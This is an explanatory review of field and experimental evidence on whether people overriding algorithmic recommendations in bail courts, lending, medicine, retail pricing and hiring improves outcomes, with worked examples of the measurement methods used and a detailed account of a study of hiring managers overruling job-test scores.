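# Does Human Discretion over Algorithmic Recommendations Improve Outcomes? The Field Evidence

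## What it means to overrule an algorithm, and when it could help

Human discretion over an algorithmic recommendation is a person's authority to decide a case differently from what the algorithm recommends. Employers, banks, courts, hospitals and retailers all give people some form of this authority. In lending, for example, a statistical model scores a loan application, and a fixed rule turns the score into a recommendation, such as to reject the applicant if the score is below a cut-off. A loan officer then reviews the score and the file, perhaps meets the applicant, and decides. A decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override.

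*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how judges can overrule an algorithm in American bail courts. The algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the recommendation along with facts the algorithm lacks, and makes the final decision. Lawmakers often want a person to keep that power. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

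The algorithm and the judge base their predictions on different information. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) express this in notation. The algorithm predicts an outcome from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history, so its prediction is f(X). The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is private information and ε is noise. Private information means facts about the case that the judge can see and the algorithm cannot. Their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. Noise means variation in judgement unrelated to the outcome, and their examples include fatigue and the defendant's demeanour. Remorse and demeanour are similar enough that a judge may be unable to tell which one an impression reflects.

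### Three comparisons

Whether the person helps depends on what the person and algorithm together are compared with. Comparing the pair with the person alone measures what the algorithm adds, and an improvement is called augmentation. Comparing the pair with the algorithm alone measures what the person's discretion adds. An organisation that already has the algorithm needs this second comparison to decide whether to allow overrides. The most demanding baseline is whichever of the two does better alone, and beating it is called synergy.

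People working with an algorithm can do better than people alone but worse than the algorithm alone. In an experiment that *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses as an illustration, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI prediction. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. When the same design was used for classifying bird images, the combination beat both, which is called synergy. People with the AI scored 90%, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

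Augmentation is the right standard where law or ethics rules out full automation. Elsewhere it can mislead, because a good algorithm can improve a weak decision-maker's results even if every override does harm. Researchers often measure only augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 came with a test of the AI alone; the pooled results showed augmentation but no synergy. Researchers can't fill this gap by reasoning from the algorithm's accuracy because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a risk score may predict better than judges do and still not improve decisions once judges receive it as advice.

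### What an override can bring in

The case for discretion rests on private information, which the person has and the algorithm lacks. Grove and Meehl (1996) retell the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. An equation predicts with probability 0.84 that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would discard the equation's forecast. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but many different rare facts like this may together affect a sizeable group of cases.

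Grove and Meehl doubted that most overrides resemble the hip cast case. A hip cast is easy to verify, and it clearly limits a person's mobility. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner can't be sure whether the change is real or how it would affect the risk of future crime. They also suspected that in many disagreements with a formula, the person is using the same facts but weighting them worse, and inconsistently from one case to the next.

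People who can overrule an algorithm can use private information, but they can also introduce noise and bias, which is consistent error in one direction. Their decisions may also reflect an agency problem, a gap between what the decision-maker is rewarded for and what the organisation wants. A loan officer paid by the number of loans may approve an applicant whom the model rejects, even when the officer knows the model is right.

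Useful private information can also inform a prediction without an override, since, as Grove and Meehl note, a formula can take a clinician's rating as one of its inputs. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a case from intensive care in which a specialist who had examined the patients predicted survival better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Its successor, APACHE-III, then outperformed such judgements. Discretion is left with the information that is too rare or too hard to record to build into the model.

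### The break-even point

When a question has only two possible answers, every override of an algorithm either corrects an error or creates one, so a person beats the algorithm only by being right in more than half of the overrides. Suppose an algorithm is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a person overrides it in 200. If the algorithm was wrong in 60 of those 200, the person corrects 60 answers and makes 140 right answers wrong, which leaves 720 right. If it was wrong in 100 of them, the corrections and new errors cancel out, and the total stays at 800.

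This test is hard to pass, even for someone skilled at finding the algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm errs in 20% of cases, so 200 overrides picked at random would correct about 40 errors and leave about 680 right answers. The person in the example corrects 60 errors, which is evidence of real skill, but the number of right answers still falls by 80. The test also gets harder as algorithms improve. An algorithm that is right in 950 of 1,000 cases makes only 50 errors, so 200 overrides must lower its accuracy however well the person chooses them.

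Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general form of the result. They assume that the person always keeps an answer on which both agree. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, synergy occurs if and only if the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the overrides. If the person is more accurate, synergy instead requires the algorithm to be right in more than half of the cases in which the person gives way to it.

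They applied the framework to seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians judged each case alone before seeing an AI's answer, and found synergy in three. In one set, radiologists classifying knee lesions on MRI scans departed from a simulated AI's answer 452 times, and the AI was wrong in 203 of these (45%). The radiologists' accuracy was 76% alone and 77% with the AI, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In another, endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions with a real AI tool departed from its answer 1,623 times, and the tool was wrong in 1,199 of these (74%). The endoscopists' accuracy was 77% alone and 80% with the tool, compared with 73% for the tool alone.

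Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but they are seldom equally bad. Suppose a loan default costs a bank four units and turning away a customer who would have repaid costs it one. An officer who rejects an applicant the model approved saves four units if the model was wrong and loses one if it was right, so these overrides save money overall if the model was wrong in more than one in five of them, or 40 in 200. An officer who approves an applicant the model rejected gains one unit if the model was wrong and loses four if it was right, so the model must be wrong in more than 160 of 200 for these overrides to make money. The record of 60 in 200, which lowered accuracy above, would therefore earn the bank 100 units if every override were a rejection and cost it 500 if every override were an approval. In general, the break-even share is the cost of the error an override risks, divided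 by the sum of that cost and the cost of the error it might prevent.

Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about an override. A judge who thinks detaining a harmless defendant is a worse mistake than the designers of a bail algorithm did will release more people than the algorithm recommends, though the judge's predictions may be no more or less accurate.

### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

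People can give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants (algorithm aversion) or follow it when other evidence shows it to be wrong (automation bias).

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who ran five experiments. In one, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Participants first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, how they themselves performed, both, or neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus on ten more students. Across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. However, participants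 had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, so the experiment measures reluctance to hand over a whole task and cannot show which individual forecasts people would override.

People are not always averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that earlier evidence was mixed and argued that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. A later meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, may reconcile some of these findings. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the task did not need a personal approach; otherwise, they avoided it.

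Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, reproduces a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the bias into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions and first built trust with ten correct ones, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary practice.

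Which error is more common seems to depend on the people and the task. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. The same article cites an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall. One person can also make both errors. In the worked example, the person ends up with 280 wrong answers, 140 from overturning good recommendations and 140 from accepting the algorithm's errors. Advising that person to trust the algorithm more would lead them to overturn fewer good recommendations but accept more bad ones. To reduce both errors, they would have to get better at telling when the algorithm is wrong.

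### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists had been comparing human judgement with formulas for decades before these terms existed. Grove and Meehl trace the work to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly more accurately than this count did, but predicted failure much less accurately. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors, who had interviews, personality tests and long questionnaires, with an equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades. The equation was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

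Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 such studies and found the formula at least as accurate as the clinician in nearly all of them. A later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, which Grove and Meehl summarise, covered 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equally accurate in another 64, and the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference meant something like 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, which makes it harder to attribute the formula's advantage to clinicians lacking information.

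Grove and Meehl concluded from this record that clinicians tend to be wrong when they depart from a formula. If they were right more often than not in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and they do not. This reasoning holds for the whole set of disagreements. But the clinicians in these studies were mostly making their own forecasts for every case, whereas someone who is given a recommendation can choose which disagreements to act on.

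In the earlier example, suppose the person alone would be right in 700 of the 1,000 cases and the algorithm in 800. Suppose also that they disagree in 300 cases, with the algorithm right in 200 of them and the person in 100. If the person overrides the algorithm every time they disagree, the number of correct decisions falls from 800 to 700. If the person overrides only in the 100 cases that look most like a broken leg, and the algorithm is wrong in 60 of those, the number rises to 820. That is better than either alone, even though the person is still less accurate overall. Grove and Meehl raised the possibility that clinicians might do well to override rarely and only on clear grounds, but wrote that they were "unaware of even a single study that addresses it".

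In a few experiments, people saw a formula's output and could try to improve on it. Dawes and colleagues report that they did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, participants picked winners of a baseball award after learning that a simple rule about team standings was right 70% of the time. They would have scored higher by always following the rule, and those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less. In another, experts distinguishing between psychiatric diagnoses had a rule based on the same test profiles they were reading, so they had little private information to add. Dawes and colleagues regretted that so few contexts had been studied.

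Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, a loan officer or judge has met the person being assessed and has incentives that a laboratory does not reproduce. Evidence on the effects of their overrides has to come from the organisations where they work, but researchers there often see outcomes only for the cases the officer or judge approved, which is known as the selective labels problem.

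## How researchers measure what an override is worth

To value an override, a researcher has to know what would have happened in the same case without it. Comparing cases in which people overrode a recommendation with cases in which they followed it doesn't show this, because people choose which cases to override. In the bail data that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or face a new arrest than defendants whom judges released on the algorithm's advice. That gap doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes, because the algorithm had already rated these defendants as riskier. They would probably have missed court or been arrested more often even if every override was sensible. The judges were also selective among high-risk defendants, releasing those with fewer prior arrests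 and convictions.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Because of the selective labels problem, the outcome of the alternative decision is often missing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant whom the model would have rejected, the company's records showed whether the borrower repaid, but when an officer rejected an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

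Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 144 of those released (18%) fail, meaning they offend or miss court. The algorithm would also release 800, including 700 of the same people.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge released** | 700 people, 105 failures | 100 people, 39 failures |
| **Judge detained** | 100 people, failures unknown | 100 people, failures unknown |

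The 800 people the algorithm would release include the 105 known failures, plus any of the 100 people in the lower left cell who would have failed. If none of those 100 would fail, the algorithm's failure rate is 105 in 800, or 13.1%. If all of them would, it is 205 in 800, or 25.6%. The judge's rate of 18% lies between the two, so researchers can't tell from the records which did better. The algorithm has a lower failure rate than the judge if fewer than 39 of the 100 would fail, because 39 of the 100 people the judge released in their place failed.

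One shortcut is to assume that the 100 detained defendants would fail as often as released defendants with the same risk scores. If that rate is 20%, the algorithm's total is 125 failures, or 15.6%, and it does better than the judge. But as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, this ignores the judge's private information. It assumes that information has no value, which is what the researcher wants to test. For example, the judge may have detained these people because of threats described in a police report that the score leaves out. If 45 of them would have failed, the algorithm's rate is 18.8% and the judge did better.

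Researchers can avoid this assumption by reporting the full range of possible results, but that range can be too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, first assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have failed. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Aims that the outcome leaves out

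Even complete records would not show what an override is worth if the decision-maker has legitimate aims that the measured outcome leaves out. Researchers call these aims omitted payoffs. A judge passing sentence may consider deterrence and just punishment as well as the risk of reoffending. Researchers who score those sentences only by reoffending will count some deliberate choices as prediction errors.

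Researchers often study bail partly because judges there are less likely to have aims the study doesn't measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a machine-learning model, the law in the court they studied told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Judges may still care more about some failures than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated their comparison counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent offences, and then weighting each failure by its estimated cost to society. If a judge did badly on missed court dates but well on violence, the judge probably had different priorities rather than predicting poorly. These checks only cover aims the researcher has data on.

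The outcome can also be a poor measure of the aim it represents. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the number that do depends partly on police resources. They have more confidence in outcomes that courts record directly, such as missed court dates. Another problem is that researchers usually score a decision by what the defendant would do if released, so demanding cash bail from someone who would reoffend counts as correct even if the person pays, goes free and reoffends.

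### Comparing frequent and infrequent overriders

An organisation with records on many decision-makers can check whether those who override more often get worse results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li did this with hiring managers who could overrule a job test. The design needs no experiment and uses real decisions made under ordinary incentives.

The main weakness of comparing people who override often with those who rarely do is that the two groups may differ in other ways. A manager in a town with few good applicants may have to make more exceptions and would also end up with weaker staff. Researchers can adjust for applicant quality or follow the same manager over time, but they can only adjust for differences they can measure.

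The quality of overrides is also hard to judge from their frequency. Two managers may each overrule the hiring test 20 times, one after calling candidates' former employers and the other on a hunch. Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they performed compared with it.

The design doesn't compare managers with the algorithm acting alone. A researcher can extrapolate the trend to a manager who never overrides, but few managers may come close to that. Those who do may override rarely because the recommendations suit their applicants unusually well.

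### Random assignment of cases to decision-makers

In some courts, the schedule determines which judge hears a case, so judges on the same shift receive similar defendants. Some of these judges are more lenient than others, and researchers can observe what happens when they release defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained.

In the example, the algorithm would release the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 700 of them, or 87.5%, and 15% of those 700 failed. Suppose that a more lenient judge, with a similar set of 1,000 defendants, releases 92.5% of the 800 with the lowest scores, and 15.8% of those released fail. A third judge releases 97.5%, and 16.6% fail. The failure rate rises by 0.8 percentage points for every 5-point increase in the share released, so if a judge released all 800, about 17% should fail, or 136 people. Subtracting the 105 known failures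 leaves 31 among the 100 people whose outcomes were missing. This is fewer than 39, so the algorithm does better than the first judge, with a failure rate of 17% rather than 18%.

The last step assumes the straight line continues beyond the most lenient judge. Without that assumption, the researcher can still use the third judge's results, which cover 780 of the 800 people and include about 129 failures. If none of the other 20 would fail, the algorithm's rate is 16.2%, and if all would, it is 18.7%. This range is much narrower than the original 13.1% to 25.6%, though it still includes the first judge's 18%. The method therefore works best where some judges release nearly everyone the algorithm would release.

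Angelova and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges to estimate the algorithm's results, and Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on such differences. The method requires the assignment of cases to be as good as random and the trend across judges to be reliable, but judges don't have to be equally good at predicting who will fail.

Both teams compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate how well a judge predicts from how strict the judge is. Suppose the algorithm releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 17% of them fail, while a stricter judge releases 600 and 15% fail. The algorithm's failure rate is higher because it releases 200 more people, who are riskier than the rest. If it released only the 600 with the lowest scores, perhaps 13% would fail, and the judge would be the worse predictor. At the same release rate, a judge who ranks defendants exactly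 as the algorithm does will have the same failure rate, so any gap reflects how well the judge predicts.

Holding the release rate fixed doesn't settle how many people a court should release. Researchers can instead weight each kind of error by the harm it does, as in the earlier lending example, and compare the totals. D'Amour notes that the harm can fall on different parties, since a lender loses money on a default while an applicant suffers from a wrongful rejection.

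This design provides an algorithm-alone benchmark, but the researcher has to estimate it because no court let the algorithm decide. If every judge sees the recommendation, the design also can't show how well judges would have done without it. Estimates for individual judges can be imprecise, so Angelova and colleagues mostly report the share of judges who did better or worse than the algorithm.

### Randomly providing the recommendation

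A researcher can also show the recommendation in a random half of cases and withhold it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation derived from them.

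Researchers can use the design to tell whether the recommendation reduced errors, even though they can't see what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 800, of whom 656 behave well and 144 fail. With it, the judge releases 810, of whom 670 behave well and 140 fail. Random allocation means both halves contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The judge released 14 more of them with the recommendation, and so must have detained about 14 fewer. There were also 4 fewer failures, so the recommendation prevented about 18 errors in total.

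This comparison measures augmentation, since the judge is free to decide in both halves. It doesn't measure what the judge's discretion adds to the algorithm. Some outcomes needed to measure that are again missing, so the researcher can only calculate a range. In the release example, the algorithm would make between 78 fewer and 122 more errors than the judge, depending on how many of the 100 people with missing outcomes would fail. That range is 200 errors wide in 1,000 cases, or 20 percentage points. D'Amour's general formula for the width, given data from a single group of decisions, is (1 + c) × s, where c is the weight given to a wrongful detention relative to a wrongful release, and s is the share of all cases in which the judge detained someone the algorithm would release. Here c is 1 and s is 10%.

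A trial can narrow the range because the judge decides some cases with the recommendation and others without it. A defendant whom the judge would detain without the recommendation might go free with it, which reveals an outcome that would otherwise be missing. In Dane County, the range was narrow enough to give an answer for some outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the recommendation would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. They note that adding a third group in which the algorithm decides alone would remove the need for a range, but the law often rules this out.

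Such a trial can also fail to detect an effect because the recommendation changes few decisions. The Dane County judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when it was hidden and about 25% when it was visible. If seeing the recommendation never pushed the judge away from it, showing it changed only about one decision in 18. Even if every change had corrected an error, the error rate would have fallen by less than 6 percentage points.

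### Randomly allowing or blocking the override

The most direct way to measure the value of an override is to block a random subset of overrides and let the rest take effect. Suppose a retailer's managers ask to change the algorithm's price on 2,000 products. The retailer accepts a random 1,000 changes and keeps the algorithm's price on the other 1,000 products. Because the managers selected all 2,000 products, their choice of which prices to change can't explain a difference between the two groups. If average profit is €10.40 per product with the managers' prices and €10.00 with the algorithm's, the average override is worth 40 cents. The online fashion retailer Zalando has run experiments in which it blocked some overrides.

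A retailer could instead decide at random, before anyone looks at a product, whether managers may change its price. This measures the value of giving managers discretion, but the effect is harder to detect. If managers change one price in ten, a gain of 40 cents per override averages only 4 cents per product, and ordinary variation in sales can easily hide it.

Both versions measure how the algorithm performs alone, because its decision takes effect in some cases and the organisation sees the result. This removes the problem of selective labels. A bank that blocked overrides at random, for example, could compare total profit with and without overrides, counting zero for each applicant it turned away. Omitted payoffs are still a problem, because a manager may have cut a price to protect the brand or keep a supplier, and this month's profit would not include those benefits.

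Experiments that randomly cancel overrides face mostly practical obstacles. A court can't let an algorithm detain people against a judge's decision for the sake of an experiment. Cases may also affect one another, as when a lower price on one coat takes sales from another. Managers who know that half their changes will be canceled may put less effort into finding information the algorithm lacks, so the experiment would undervalue the overrides they would otherwise make.

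### Effects of repeated exposure

People may use an algorithm differently after a hundred cases than they did at first. They may learn where it goes wrong, begin to accept whatever it recommends, or grow tired of its alerts and ignore them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance from 2023 to mid-2026. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with exposure or persisted after people lost access. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

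They define four effects, each comparing decisions made at the same time. Suppose that in the tenth week of a trial, doctors who have never had the algorithm are right in 75% of cases. Doctors who receive it for the first time that week are right in 83%, and doctors who have had it throughout are right in 79%. Doctors who had it for nine weeks and have just lost it are right in 72%.

- The immediate effect is the gain on first use, or 83 − 75 = 8 percentage points.
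- The habituation effect is the change due to earlier use, or 79 − 83 = −4 points.
- The global effect compares constant use with none, or 79 − 75 = 4 points. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the algorithm with those who never had it, or 72 − 75 = −3 points. A negative figure suggests that using the algorithm has weakened their own skills.

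A trial that reported only the global effect would show a modest benefit but not that half of the initial gain had disappeared. If an algorithm does harm at first but helps later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest training people before they use it on real cases. If the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training or showing the recommendation only where it is most likely to help. Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone whether a benefit faded because doctors trusted the algorithm too much or too little, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews.

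Trials that randomise case by case, as in Dane County, can misestimate even the global effect. Someone who sees the recommendation in half of cases gets half the exposure of someone who always sees it, and their decisions in the other cases may not reflect how they would decide if they had never used it. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become more likely to agree with the algorithm as they use it, whether or not it is right. Over a long trial, the estimated benefit is then too low by (1 − p)(2a − 1)b, where p is the share of cases with a recommendation, a is the algorithm's accuracy, and b is the increase in agreement that constant exposure would eventually cause. If p is 50%, a is 80% and b is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit by 6 points. If people instead lose patience with the algorithm each time it errs, the trial overstates the benefit, because people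 who see it in every case would lose patience faster. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no evidence that recommendations in previous cases affected later decisions, but its test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always have the algorithm, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at staggered times. At each point, researchers could compare people with different histories and estimate all four effects. The design needs many people. In simulations of growing agreement, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 decision-makers when habits changed strongly, and about 3,700 when they changed weakly. The median trial in their review had 89. For many trials of that size, case-by-case randomisation may still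 give the better estimate of the global effect, but it can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions.

Wang and Baiocchi's framework also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and gives a single recommended decision. Large language models usually give longer answers that depend on how the user phrases the question, and they can adapt to the user over time. A trial of such a system would have to track changes in both the person and the model, and Wang and Baiocchi leave its design to future work.

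## Hiring managers who overrule test scores

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers at 15 firms who could overrule the results of an online job test. The firms were all filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes on questions about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers' answers related to their later performance, especially how long they stayed. The firms adopted the test location by location in the years up to about 2013, so it predates the language models many recruiters now use.

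Managers saw each applicant's colour but not the individual answers behind it. They also had a résumé and an interview, neither of which went into the algorithm. Firms encouraged managers to consider the test, and a few had policies against hiring low scorers, but managers could usually hire whomever they preferred. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from about 400,000 applicants. In an average month at a given location, a manager hired 23% of the green applicants, 18% of the yellow and 8% of the red.

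### What the test added

The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training. Among workers who were hired after testing began and later left, greens stayed an average of 122 days, yellows 110 and reds 92.

Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires made with and without it while controlling for differences between locations and years. In the 2017 revision, testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points, or just over 25%. This is the effect of augmentation, since managers made the hiring decisions both before and after the test was adopted.

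In drafts from 2015 and 2016, Hoffman and colleagues put the gain at 15%. The lower figure is based only on workers who had left by the time the records ended, which excludes many of the longest stays. Suppose two people start work 200 days before the records end. One leaves after 100 days and the other stays for 400. Only the first person is counted, so average tenure appears to be 100 days when it is 250. The problem is worse for people hired with the test, because they started more recently and 25% of them still had the job when the records ended, compared with 19% of earlier hires.

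The 2017 revision includes both current and former employees, and treats a current employee's tenure so far as a minimum. When Hoffman and colleagues limited the newer analysis to people who had left, the gain was about 14%, close to the original figure. The 25% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 43%.

### A model of informed and biased managers

A manager who hires a yellow applicant over a green one may have learned something useful in the interview, or may be biased or mistaken. The firm usually can't tell which. Hoffman and colleagues built a model to show how each possibility would affect the quality of hires. In the model, the manager's payoff from hiring someone is

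U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the worker's quality, b is whatever else sways the manager, and k is the weight the manager puts on b. A shared hobby or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker could raise b. A manager with k = 0 wants what the firm wants, while a manager with k = 1 ignores quality. Managers can't observe a directly, but they see the test result and a private signal, s = a + ε, where ε is noise. A manager whose signal has less noise is better informed.

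Suppose a firm measures a worker's quality by how many days they stay, and the test predicts 120 days for a green applicant and 110 for a yellow one. An unbiased manager with no private information always chooses the green applicant. But if the manager learns in the interview that the yellow applicant will probably stay 130 days, the manager chooses that person instead, and the firm gains 10 days.

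Now suppose a manager with k = 0.5 expects the green applicant to stay 120 days and the yellow one 100, but likes the yellow applicant more (b is 10 for green and 40 for yellow). The manager's payoff is 65 for the green applicant (0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 10) and 70 for the yellow one (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40). The manager hires the yellow applicant, and the firm loses 20 days of expected tenure.

Better information and greater bias both lead managers to override the test more often, but better information improves the quality of hires, while greater bias lowers it no matter how much the manager knows. An unbiased manager uses extra information only to find better workers, so if managers differed only in how much they knew, those who overrode the test more often would make better hires. If frequent overriders instead make worse hires than managers who mostly follow the test, bias or error must explain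 some of their overrides.

The model doesn't distinguish between a manager who knowingly favours certain applicants, which is an agency problem, and one who misjudges them. The remedies may differ, since tying pay to the quality of hires could help with favouritism, and feedback on past hires could help with misjudgement.

The worse results of managers who often override the test don't prove that a firm should follow the test alone. Suppose workers chosen by the test alone would stay 120 days on average, those hired by a manager who overrides it occasionally stay 130, and those hired by a manager who overrides it often stay 125. Both managers do better than the test, even though the frequent overrider does worse than the occasional one. In the 2015 draft, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that firms could improve their hires by limiting managers' discretion. In the published abstract, they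 make the narrower claim that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error, and not only because they know more.

### Counting overrides fairly

Hoffman and colleagues call a hire against the test an exception. Simply counting yellow and red hires would make a manager with few green applicants look like a frequent overrider. They instead count order violations, meaning pairs in which a manager hired the lower-scoring applicant and left the higher-scoring one unhired. The exception rate divides these by the largest number possible with the same applicants and the same number of hires:

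exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)] ÷ maximum possible

Suppose a manager has 10 green and 5 yellow applicants, and hires 3 greens and 2 yellows. Each yellow hire passes over the 7 remaining greens, which makes 2 × 7 = 14 violations. The manager could have made at most 5 × 10 = 50 violations, by hiring all 5 yellows and none of the 10 greens. The exception rate is 14 in 50, or 28%.

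The 28% violation rate differs from the share of hires that went against the test, which is 2 in 5. Picking five of these 15 applicants at random would produce about 12 violations on average, or 24%, so the manager slightly favoured yellow applicants.

The average exception rate was 22%, in pools that averaged 260 applicants. Most managers made some use of the test, since 86% of hires came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced.

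### Managers who overrode more had shorter-lived hires

Exception rates varied between managers with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location, adjusting for the local job market and for the number and scores of their applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed about 5% less time (0.056 log points), or about five days less for a worker who would otherwise stay 99 days. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about 10%.

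Hires would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for how often they overrule test scores than at one whose managers were all at the 90th.

Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. At a location with an average exception rate, testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points. That gain shrank by 0.14 log points for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. By this estimate, testing lengthened tenure by about 10% at a location one standard deviation above the average rate and by about 46% at a location one standard deviation below it.

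The link between managers' exception rates and tenure depends somewhat on how researchers measure exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues tried three other definitions. With all their adjustments, two gave a similar, statistically significant result, and the third gave a much smaller one that could be due to chance.

### Other explanations for the shorter tenure

The researchers could see who started work but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned a manager down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would wrongly count as an override. Unattractive jobs could produce many of these false exceptions and also lose workers quickly. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where managers were less likely to have run out of green applicants. The link between exceptions and faster departures became stronger,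 at 0.11 log points per standard deviation. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though some managers may still have been worse at persuading good applicants to accept.

No one randomly assigned discretion either, so managers who often overrode the test may have differed from other managers in ways the data don't record. In the 2016 revision, Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that their method relies on theory instead of an experiment. Even at the same location, one manager could regularly receive weaker green applicants than another.

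Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants hired through overrides with higher-scoring applicants whom managers passed over one month but hired at the same location later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results were clearer for reds, with passed-over greens staying roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and passed-over yellows roughly 12% longer.

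Hiring a yellow applicant over a green one may therefore have done the firms little harm, but hiring a red one over either was usually a mistake. However, this comparison has the selective labels problem too, because it includes only passed-over applicants who eventually got a job. Those whom managers never hired may have been worse.

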